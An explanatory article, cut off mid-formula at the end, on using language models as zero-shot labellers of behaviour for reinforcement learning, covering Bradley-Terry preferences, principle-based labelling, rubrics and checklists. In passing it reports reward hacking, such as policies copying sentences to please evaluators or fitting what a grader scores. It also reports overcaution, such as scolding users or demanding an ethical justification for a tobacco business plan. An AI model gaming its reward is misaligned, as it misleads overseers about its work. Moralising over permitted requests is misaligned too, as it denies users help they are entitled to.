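# Using language models zero-shot to label behaviour for reinforcement learning

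## Reward from human judgement and reward from a language model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for how well it did, and shifts towards the actions that scored highly. Video games have a built-in score, but many other tasks don't, so somebody has to supply one. Since 2022, researchers have also obtained scores from large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe the wanted behaviour in words, show the model a record of what the program did, and train the program on the model's judgement. In the zero-shot form of the method, the model is given the description but no labelled examples of good or bad behaviour.

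### Policies, trajectories and rewards

The program being trained, called the agent, follows a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) breaks this process into steps. In each step, the agent starts in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A lookup table can store the whole policy for a small problem, while a neural network is used for a large one. A *trajectory* is the record of what the agent saw and did over all or part of an episode. The *reward* is a single number for each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total. Later rewards usually count for a little less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

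Language models fit the same scheme. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Many methods treat prompts as independent, so each trajectory is one step long and each response receives one reward. When a language model provides the judgements, it is called the *labeller* to distinguish it from the policy, which is the model being trained.

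A reward function can use only what the program can measure, which makes some tasks hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and nobody knows exactly what function of camera pixels and joint angles describes a well-scrambled egg. A rough formula is easy to write, but the policy will often earn high reward from it through behaviour that the task's author did not want, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

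"Negotiate politely" is no easier to turn into a reward formula, even though everything happens in text. If the author awards a point for every "please" and "thank you", the policy can pad its messages with thanks while making insulting offers. A penalty for insults needs a list of insults, and the author must still decide how much politeness is worth a slightly worse price. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) raises the same difficulty about a "versatile" negotiator and adds that users differ. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who cares about the relationship with the company may want a flexible one, so each would need a separate formula.

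People can recognise politeness much more easily than they can define it. Most readers can say which of two replies is more polite, and Liu and colleagues note that such comparisons are often much easier than writing the ideal reply.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Researchers had been trying for some years to learn rewards from people's comparisons, mostly on small problems or with hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used neural networks to apply the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran in parallel. The policy acted and produced trajectories. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from those trajectories and marked the better clip, a tie, or "can't tell". A second network, the *reward model*, adjusted its scores to fit the marks collected so far, and the policy trained on those scores without access to the game's own score.

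The reward model reduces the amount of behaviour that people have to judge. A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to watch. A network trained on a small sample of human judgements can score the rest of the experience. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

To get from choices to numbers, the researchers used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, then

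P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

For clips, r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of clip A. If clip A has reward 3 and clip B has reward 2, the formula predicts that people will choose A with probability exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Chess rating systems likewise use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

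Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. This is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, and researchers usually rescale the scores before training. In practice, comparing two rude replies shows which is less rude, but not that both are unacceptable.

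Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, and training lowers the sum of these penalties over all pairs. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, which lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71.

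Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained on the true reward totals, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were harder to fit. On Atari, neither had a consistent advantage.

The 2017 results were uneven but good enough to make the approach standard. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no one had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies improved substantially on most of the seven games, but the Qbert policy never got past the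 first level.

The contractors who judged behaviour in these experiments worked from short written instructions, and the wording affected the policy. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the instructions put standing upright first, and the policy trained on these human judgements beat one trained on error-free comparisons computed from the official reward. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start and none during training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and it played endless rallies because the reward model had captured only part of the goal.

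*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. The policy was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and people picked the best of four continuations instead of the better of two clips. The formula becomes the exponential of the chosen option's reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all four. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach the model a style. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

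Training on summaries used 60,000 choices and worked less well. The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Evaluators liked the results, perhaps because some of them checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often people agree. On four-way choices about sentiment and about summaries of Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Researchers and hired labellers agreed only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the summaries.

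### A language model in the labeller's place

By 2019, the routine consisted of a written instruction, records of behaviour and a question about which behaviour was better. A capable language model can take all three as input. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the probability that an AI system prefers A to B replaces the probability that a person does, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) did this for one half of its training signal, using a model to judge harmlessness and people to judge helpfulness. Kwon and colleagues used a language model's answers as the reward itself for agents in simple games and negotiations.

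A contractor in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds to judge each pair and could work only a limited number of hours. Language models are cheap and fast enough that a developer can relabel everything after rewording the instruction, or drop the reward model and use the labeller's own score as the policy's reward throughout training. The second option is called *direct reward*.

Human and AI labels also contain different kinds of error. Different people make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out over thousands of judgements. If a single model labels every pair and is biased towards long answers, that bias affects all the labels, and collecting more of them will not dilute it. According to Liu and colleagues, the important questions are how closely the AI's judgements match human ones and how its bias affects the policy trained on them.

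The *task description* is the text given to the labeller to describe the wanted behaviour. A *label* is a judgement of one behaviour, such as "yes", "no" or 7 out of 10. A *preference* is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better. Labellers can also express a preference as a pair of probabilities, called a *soft label*. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) took the soft label from the probabilities that the language model gave to answering "1" and "2", for example 0.6 and 0.4.

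Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a soft label carries more information than a bare choice because it indicates how large the gap between r(A) and r(B) should be. For a single pair with a bare choice of A, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, so the fit always pulls towards a wider gap. With a soft label of 0.6 to 0.4, the penalty is lowest at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and rises beyond it. The fit therefore preserves near ties, provided that the labeller's 0.6 reflects a 60% chance.

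In *zero-shot* labelling, the prompt describes the task but includes no labelled examples. *Few-shot* labelling adds some examples. Kwon and colleagues made this distinction, and suggested using examples for aims that are hard to define, such as versatility, and a phrase alone for concepts the model is likely to know already. By the same standard, the people who labelled text in 2019 were not working zero-shot, since their instructions came with about 100 example comparisons. The term refers only to what is in the prompt. A zero-shot labeller still uses what it learned from its training data, and a careful developer will still collect some human labels to check it against.

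That check measures *agreement*, the share of cases in which the labeller's choice matches a human label or a known correct one. Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to a plain choice, scored it 1 if it matched the human preference and 0 if it didn't, and averaged the scores. Choosing at random from each pair would give about 50%. Rounding discards the labeller's confidence, so a soft label of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. And 100% isn't a sensible target where people disagree among themselves as much as they did in 2019.

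### Two other routes from words to reward

A language model can also turn a description into a reward without labels or preferences, by writing the reward function as computer code. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, Eureka. It gives a language model the task description and the source code of the simulated environment, and samples several candidate reward programs. It trains a policy on each candidate, keeps the program whose policy did best, and asks the model to improve on it in the next round. People can read the finished program, and running it takes almost no compute. But the program can only use quantities that the environment exposes, so it is far better at rewarding the angle of a robot's hand than the tone of a negotiator's message. Eureka also needs a separate measure of success to pick the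 best candidate.

The other route compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text or an image. Models such as CLIP, which was trained on a large collection of images paired with text, give a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings. In one method that Cao and colleagues describe, the system measures how similar the agent's current view is to the task sentence and to a set of alternative sentences, converts the similarities into probabilities, and gives a reward of 1 when the probability of the task sentence passes a threshold. Unlike a labeller, which takes a record of what the agent did and answers a question about it, this method involves no question and produces no answer that a person could read and dispute.

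### The order of the work

To train a policy on zero-shot labels, a developer first writes the task description, then presents the behaviour in a form the labeller can process, such as a transcript, a summary of game events or a series of images. The developer prompts the labeller for a label on one trajectory or a preference between two, and converts the answers into numbers, through a reward model or as direct reward. Before training, the developer compares a sample of the answers with human judgements, while mistakes are still easy to fix. The developer also has to monitor the policy during training, because it will produce behaviour that was absent from the sample, as the Pong policy did with its endless rallies.

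## Writing the task description

The prompts that Kwon and colleagues gave to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, have four parts. The first explains the task, such as the rules of a game. The second states the user's objective, in words or through examples. The third is the episode as text, which a small hand-written program produces from the states and actions. The text can cover the whole trajectory or only the final outcome. The fourth is a question about whether the agent's behaviour met the objective. Another small program searches the reply for "Yes" or "No" and converts the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

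The task description is the first two parts of the prompt, the rules and the objective. The user writes it once, before training, and only the episode changes afterwards. The rules mattered little in one test. Kwon and colleagues removed them from their prompts for the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. Labelling accuracy rose by 8% on average with one version and fell by 4.4% with another. Both versions included labelled examples, though, which may have made the rules redundant.

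### Four games and four objectives

Two of the three tasks that Kwon and colleagues studied were few-shot. The Ultimatum Game prompts contained ten labelled examples, or one with an explanation, and the prompts for a negotiation over books, hats and balls contained three. Only the third task, a set of matrix games, was zero-shot. In a matrix game, two players each choose one of two actions, and a table gives both players' payoffs for each of the four possible outcomes. The researchers used four well-known games (Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma) and four objectives:

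- Total welfare: the outcome with the largest sum of rewards.
- Equality: any outcome that gives both players the same reward.
- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls: the outcome in which the worse-off player gets the most.
- Pareto-optimality: any outcome in which neither player could get more without the other getting less.

The researchers listed the four outcomes in the prompt as multiple-choice options, left out the name of the game, and asked which options satisfied the objective. They told GPT-3 to think step by step and ended the prompt with the beginning of a definition, such as "Total welfare is", for GPT-3 to complete. To reduce the number of queries, they collected the labels for each game all at once and stored them for training, so these prompts had no episode part. They read the answers themselves because the wording varied too much for a program to parse. The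 policy observed nothing and chose one of the four outcomes. They trained it for 500 steps, with three random seeds.

GPT-3's labelling accuracy averaged 0.61 when the prompt named an objective. When the prompt named none and asked only which options the players should select, accuracy was 0.19, not far above the 0.125 expected from random answers. Policies trained on the labels reached 0.88 with an objective and 0.54 without one, compared with 1.0 for policies trained on the true reward.

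The policies did better than their labels because their test was easier. A labelling answer scored 0 if it included any wrong outcome, whereas a policy needed to find only one correct outcome. Suppose GPT-3 marks options A and B as good when only A is. The answer scores 0, but a policy that receives the same reward for both may settle on A and score 1, or just as easily settle on B and score 0. Such luck also helps explain why the policies trained without an objective reached 0.54. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, three of the four outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so a policy that chooses at random is right 75% of the time. The score of 0.88 should therefore be compared with 0.54, which means the description added about 0.34.

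Policies trained for total welfare and equality were always right, while those for the other two objectives were right 75% of the time. GPT-3 completed three of the definitions correctly. For Rawlsian fairness, it described the least a player could get if the other player maximised their own reward, which is closer to one player's guaranteed payoff than to a rule about fairness. Even when its definition was correct, GPT-3 sometimes misapplied it and gave the wrong label.

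Kwon and colleagues also scrambled the games by assigning the same four pairs of payoffs to different actions. In Chicken, for example, the outcome that usually pays each player 2 now paid one player 3 and the other 1. The payoffs that satisfied each objective were still on the list, so a labeller that used only the numbers would have done equally well. Accuracy fell for most objectives, and the advantage over the prompt without an objective shrank from 48 percentage points to 36. The researchers suspected that GPT-3 had seen these famous games with their usual payoffs in its training data. If so, part of its accuracy came from familiarity, which won't help on a new task.

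The researchers tried different prompts on Battle of the Sexes until they found one that gave accurate labels, then used the same structure for all four games. They kept Battle of the Sexes in the test, so one of the four games had already been used to choose the prompt. Although the prompt contained no examples, the researchers needed known answers to choose it.

### A correct label for a bad outcome

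GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, which would probably make fewer mistakes on these games. A better labeller can't repair a description that asks for the wrong thing, however. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The four objectives produce these labels:

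| Outcome | Payoffs | Equality | Total welfare | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Only the second defects | 0, 5 | no | no | no | yes |
| Only the first defects | 5, 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | yes | no | no | no |

If the description asks for "equal rewards", the labeller is right to mark mutual defection as good. The policy then earns the same reward for (1, 1) as for (3, 3), so once it has found mutual defection, it gains nothing by switching to another outcome. Checking the labels against the stated objective would show perfect accuracy, because the fault is in the description. Its writer presumably wanted both players to do well and forgot that equal rewards can also be low.

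"Total welfare" avoids this mistake because mutual defection has a total of 2 and mutual cooperation a total of 6. But if the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 7, it selects an outcome where one player gets nothing, because that outcome now has the largest total, 7. "Equal rewards, and as high as possible" selects mutual cooperation in both versions of the game. To arrive at that wording, the writer has to check the first draft against every outcome and notice the bad one it allows. That takes a minute with four outcomes, but nobody can do it for every reply a chatbot might write.

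### From a single word to a list of principles

The shortest task description is the name of a concept. This works for a term with one settled meaning, such as "Pareto-optimal", but is risky for everyday words. In the negotiation task, Kwon and colleagues defined a "versatile" negotiator as one who never makes the same proposal twice, a definition few readers would guess from the word.

When the prompt included examples, the choice of word made little difference. Labelling accuracy for the "stubborn" style was 0.97, and it fell only to 0.91 when the researchers used "headstrong", "obstinate" and "froward" instead. Changing or removing the explanations that accompanied the examples had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 0.79. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so the description itself has to include the explanation. For a narrow aim, one sentence may be enough, such as "Alice never makes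 the same proposal twice", which leaves little ambiguity for the labeller.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for harmlessness, which is too broad an aim to cover in one sentence. In their labelling step, the policy writes two responses to a prompt that is likely to draw out harmful behaviour. The labeller then receives the conversation, one principle picked at random, and the responses marked (A) and (B). The text ends with "The answer is:", and the probabilities that the labeller gives to (A) and (B) become a soft label. Under one principle, the labeller must choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Under another, it must choose the less harmful response but avoid one that is too "preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

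The researchers made 182,831 comparisons this way and trained a reward model on them and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The method was not strictly zero-shot, because the prompt also included a few worked examples of the labelling task.

Because each pair is labelled using one randomly selected principle, the reward model learns a kind of average of the principles. Suppose twelve principles would give response A a soft label of 0.9 for a certain type of pair, and the other four would give it 0.3. Over many similar pairs, the labels average 0.75. A concern therefore gains weight when more principles mention it. Three of the 16 are about avoiding responses that sound preachy, over-reactive or condescending, so about 19% of the comparisons use one of them. Only one mentions whether a response is suitable for children, and it is used in about 6%. Adding a principle also reduces the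 weight of all the others, which its author may not intend.

Bai and colleagues reported that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model notably more robust than using the same one every time, though they described this as a qualitative impression. In an earlier stage, where a model revised its own responses, the number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores. They also rewrote some principles after seeing trained policies scold users, and the new wording seemed to help. They said they had chosen the principles fairly ad hoc and wanted a wider group of people to redo them.

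### Rubrics and checklists

A *rubric* splits the description into criteria that the labeller can check one by one. Recent work usually uses a new rubric for every prompt, so that the criteria can mention the facts a good answer needs. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A language model read each question with a reference answer and wrote at least seven criteria, sorted into "essential", "important", "optional" and "pitfall". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter policy.

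One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because a rapid full correction is risky. Of the rubric's seven criteria, the essential ones are applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 units. The important ones include explaining why the first dose is only partial.

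Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the labeller gives each criterion a yes or a no, and

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights).

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A response earns the pitfall weight by avoiding the mistake. In the implicit version, the labeller reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10.

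The weights for the bicarbonate question add up to 5.3. A response that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but recommends all 780 units, roughly five times the right dose, earns 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 and fails the other criteria. Its reward is 1.7/5.3, or about 0.32. Under the instructions for writing the medical rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but a weighted sum cannot enforce that rule. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle and that the implicit version did best overall.

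Compared with a plain score from 1 to 10, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains. A smaller experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations shows more clearly what the rubric contributed:

| What the labeller received during training | Policy's HealthBench score |
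|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The third row is the closest to zero-shot labelling, because nobody supplied a correct answer. It beats the plain score by 8 points. The stronger model that wrote those rubrics may have contributed medical knowledge, but writing out the criteria before judging also helped when the labeller, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the rubrics itself using only what it already knew (the policy scored 32.7%). The reference answer added about 4 points more.

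Specific content mattered more than elaborate structure. A fixed rubric for all questions, covering only correctness, completeness, concision and helpfulness, did worse than question-specific rubrics. Removing the pitfalls made no difference to the score, and removing the importance labels raised it slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. The HealthBench results need caution because GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, which uses rubrics too, so the policy may partly have learned to write what that grader scores highly. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because it has fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

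*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary chatbot requests. For each of 130,000 instructions, the large open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a list of yes-or-no questions and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100. The same model then scored two responses 25 times on each question, and the researchers averaged the scores. For requirements that code can check, such as how often a letter appears, they also averaged in the result of a small program. The response with the higher weighted score was preferred, and the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model directly on these preferences, without a reward model.

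The researchers also ran the labeller with an almost identical prompt but no checklist. The first three benchmarks below test whether responses follow detailed instructions, and the last two test general usefulness:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without checklists | Trained with checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
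| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Training on the labeller's judgements improved the policy on every benchmark when the labeller used a checklist, and made it slightly worse on every benchmark when it didn't. The programs account for only part of the difference, since the policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. The paper's title overstates the case a little, because a policy trained with a leading reward model scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, well above the checklist policy. But that reward model lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5.

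In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One response was a good translation, and the other mixed fragments of several languages. Without a checklist, the labeller gave both 100 points. With a checklist of questions about whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave the first 95.2 and the second 0.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used automatic answer checks for problems with a fixed solution and rubrics for open questions, and found that the combination worked better than either one alone. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies expert-guided rubrics to agents, which Gunjal and colleagues had left for future work.

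### What the description leaves open

Even a rubric with twenty criteria covers only some of the ways a response can be good or bad. Early in the checklist experiments, policies sometimes wrote a general overview of a response instead of the response itself. A person reading the original checklists would have taken for granted that a response had to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone. The researchers added this requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100.

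Checklist scores also lagged on safety. On a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences, they picked the better response in 71.4% of the safety cases, compared with 93.0% for the leading reward model. This is probably because the checklist comes from the user's instruction, and a user who wants something harmful doesn't ask for a refusal. The researchers did not intend the method to replace safety training.

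The labeller fills such gaps with its own assumptions about what people want. People disagree about how much to leave to it, including those who write such documents for AI companies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company keeps a long public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide where to draw every line, and people would have nothing concrete to debate. It also argues that greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values, and that ambiguity does more harm as models do more on their own. The Model Spec therefore combines firm rules, defaults that users can change, lists of considerations for grey areas, and short examples.

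One of those examples is a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. A labeller told to choose the more ethical response could easily prefer the violation. Both choices are consistent with the word "ethical", so whoever writes the description has to decide which one the labeller should prefer.

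In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Joe, who helped write the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude but was speaking only for himself, argued for relying more on the model's judgement. He said that current models understand ordinary words and moral common sense very well, and that strict rules can make them behave worse because rules rarely capture everything people know intuitively. He recommended explaining the reasons behind an instruction so that the model can apply it sensibly in new cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "we want both players to do well, and neither to exploit the other" would probably produce better labels than "equal rewards", even though it is less precise.

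Joe's argument is strongest where most people would fill the gap the same way, as with the unrequested overview. It is weaker for the tobacco plan, because reasonable people disagree about it. Gunjal and colleagues' results support adding detail, but they come from medicine and science, where an expert or a textbook can often supply the missing criteria.

When people differ, it matters whose assumptions the labeller has absorbed. Some come from the text it was trained on, and others from its developer. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. Joe also thought such a document was more important for creating and grading training data than for giving the model instructions. So when a developer asks Claude to "choose the more helpful response", Claude probably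 applies some of Anthropic's idea of helpfulness as well as the common meaning of the word.

An experiment with public input suggests that a task description can depend substantially on who writes it. Anthropic (2023) collected statements from members of the public about how an AI should behave, kept those with broad support in both opinion groups that emerged, and turned them into 75 principles. Anthropic estimated that these shared roughly 50% of their concepts and values with the company's own constitution. Staff also had to make subjective choices when they rewrote statements such as "The AI should not do X" in the form "Choose the response that is more X". Some of the resulting principles were very open-ended. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which leaves the labeller to decide what a good quality is.

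The overlap figure comes from comparing two documents, so it doesn't show how a labeller behaves when a description is vague. To test that directly, researchers could give the labeller a vague description and compare its choices with those of different groups of people. Neither Gunjal and colleagues nor the checklist researchers did this, so their results show that filling gaps in the description helps, but not whose views the labeller's choices reflect when the gaps are left open.

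Developers can find some gaps before training. Asking the labeller to define the objective first, as Kwon and colleagues did, reveals misunderstandings like the one about Rawlsian fairness. The checklist researchers had a model examine responses of varying quality and list the ways they could fail, instead of writing the checklist from the instruction alone. This raised the trained policy's FollowBench score from 72.8 to 75.3 and its IFEval score from 76.9 to 78.6, with almost no change on InFoBench. OpenAI tests its models on scenarios drawn from the Model Spec, partly to check that they interpret it as intended. Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the company revises the Spec as it receives feedback and finds new cases that the Spec needs to cover.

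## Presenting the agent's behaviour to the model

The labeller judges a representation of the behaviour, such as a sentence, a list of coordinates or a set of images. Anything missing from that representation cannot affect the label. If the record of a negotiation contains only "sold for $40", the labeller cannot tell a polite sale from a rude one, whatever the task description.

The missing quality can still change during training. If rude negotiators close deals faster and the labeller favours fast deals, the policy will drift towards rudeness even though no label covers it.

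Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee to a desk. On the way, it bumps into a person and spills some of the coffee. A developer could record the episode in several ways:

| Record | What the labeller receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | "The cup is on the desk." | The collision and the spill |
| Event captions | "Picked up the cup." "Passed a person." "Put down the cup." | Whether the robot touched the person |
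| States as text | Coordinates of the robot, cup and person at every step | The spill, unless a sensor measures it |
| One image | A picture of the cup on the desk | Everything before the picture |
| Video | A series of frames | Whatever happened off camera or between frames |

### Outcomes, whole trajectories and captions

The shortest record is the final outcome, which takes about one sentence per episode. It is enough when the description concerns only the result, as in the matrix games. On longer tasks, an untrained policy fails nearly every time. If the task is to put a cup on a desk, thousands of records will read "the cup is not on the desk", and the labeller has no basis for ranking an attempt that nearly succeeded above one that never left the kitchen.

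Whole trajectories show how far the agent got in each attempt, but they are much longer. If each state consists of six numbers and an episode lasts 100 steps, a pair of trajectories contains 1,200 numbers, and 10,000 pairs contain 12 million. A collision may take up only three of the 100 steps, and the labeller has to find them.

Some games print a caption when something notable happens, and researchers have had language models judge these captions in the dungeon game NetHack. The same captions recur, so a developer can label each one once and reuse the label. But a caption judged alone doesn't show what the agent did before. "The door opens" may be a good sign the first time, but the caption is the same after the agent has opened and closed that door fifty times.

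### States written as text

A simulator stores the state as numbers, which a short program can write out for the labeller. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2025) did this for Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Tu, Sun and colleagues converted pairs of trajectories into lists of coordinates, gave GPT-4o-mini the lists and the task, and asked which trajectory was better. To measure accuracy, they compared its answers with those of a "scripted teacher", a program that picks the trajectory with the higher official reward.

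On a task where the arm has to press a button, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the scripted teacher's only 58.2% of the time, not much better than guessing. Many of the pairs were hard to judge in any format. In one, the first arm drifted upwards with large movements and the second moved back and to the left with smaller ones, and neither pressed the button. Tu and colleagues call this "query ambiguity" and say that people would struggle with it too. The scripted teacher always marks one of the two as better, even when the difference in reward is tiny, so some of GPT-4o-mini's errors were probably on pairs that were nearly tied.

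Agreement rose to 64.8% when the researchers asked about each pair twice, reversing the order of the trajectories the second time, and discarded contradictory answers. It reached 72.3% when they also had GPT-4o-mini write imaginary trajectories in the text format, as lists of coordinates. Each imaginary trajectory started from the same state as the better real one in a pair and did the task better still. A program checked its length and format and converted it back into states, and the reward model trained on it as the preferred member of a new pair. The imaginary arm's movements could break the laws of physics because only the reward model used them.

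The extra pairs improved the reward model and then the policy, whose later trajectories were easier to tell apart, so the last gain doesn't mean that GPT-4o-mini became better at reading coordinates. Across several Meta-World tasks, the full method matched or beat the success rates of policies trained with the scripted teacher. Label accuracy measured on an untrained policy's behaviour can therefore poorly predict the outcome of training.

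Coordinates also leave out information. The trajectories in this experiment contained states but no actions, so a labeller could not tell how hard the motors were working unless the effort showed in the movement. The prompt also has to explain the coordinates, because a position such as (0.12, 0.65, 0.20) means little to a labeller that doesn't know which axis points up or where the button is.

### Judgements that a program should make

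Even a complete and unambiguous record can be too hard for a labeller to read accurately. Dong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* using Darkroom, a game on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, the agent moves one square or stays still, and earns a point if it is on the goal square. The researchers gave a language model these rules and every position in two trajectories, and asked which trajectory was better. The prompt also included one worked example, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

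When both trajectories reach the goal, the right label depends only on which one spends more steps there. Four open Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including one specialised in mathematics, still did poorly, mainly because they could not count those steps accurately. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, labelled all 100 randomly chosen pairs correctly. In a sample response, ChatGPT uses a few lines of Python to count 68 of 100 steps at the goal in one trajectory and 71 of 100 in the other.

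Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to tool use. But they changed the model and its access to tools at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The prompt also told the models to return their decision directly, which may have kept the smaller ones from counting step by step. A perfect score on 100 pairs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

Darkroom doesn't need a language model, because a program that knows the goal square can count each agent's visits to it without mistakes. If neither trajectory reaches the goal, the suggestion in the prompt is to compare how far each agent ends up from it, which is also simple arithmetic. With the goal at column 5, row 9, an agent that stops at column 5, row 2 is seven moves away.

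Most real tasks involve both quantities that a program can compute and qualities that it can't. For the coffee robot, a program could compute the delivery time and the smallest distance to a person, and the labeller could use those figures to judge whether the robot behaved considerately. Using these figures shortens the prompt and removes the counting errors, but the developer may choose the wrong ones. For example, a record with only the delivery time and the smallest distance would not show that the robot blocked a doorway for a minute.

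### Using people's comments to find the relevant moments

In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) used people's comments to decide which quantities mattered. A person gives the preference, and a language model only interprets the person's explanation. The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a star while moving among three people.

Participants watched two videos, chose the better one, and could write down why. GPT-4 received a short description of the situation, the comment, and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to a human, and speed. For each feature the comment referred to, GPT-4 reported whether the person approved of the robot's behaviour and whether the value was high or low. The prompt contained no worked examples. When one person wrote that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace", GPT-4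 returned "positive, high" for distance to a human and "positive, low" for speed.

A program then calculated the features at every step of the preferred clip. For this comment, it would pick out the stretch where the robot was farthest from people and the stretch where it was slowest. Holk and colleagues call such stretches highlights, and they added them to the usual training of the reward model. In simplified form, training minimises

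preference penalty − α₊ × (predicted reward in praised stretches) + α₋ × (predicted reward in criticised stretches),

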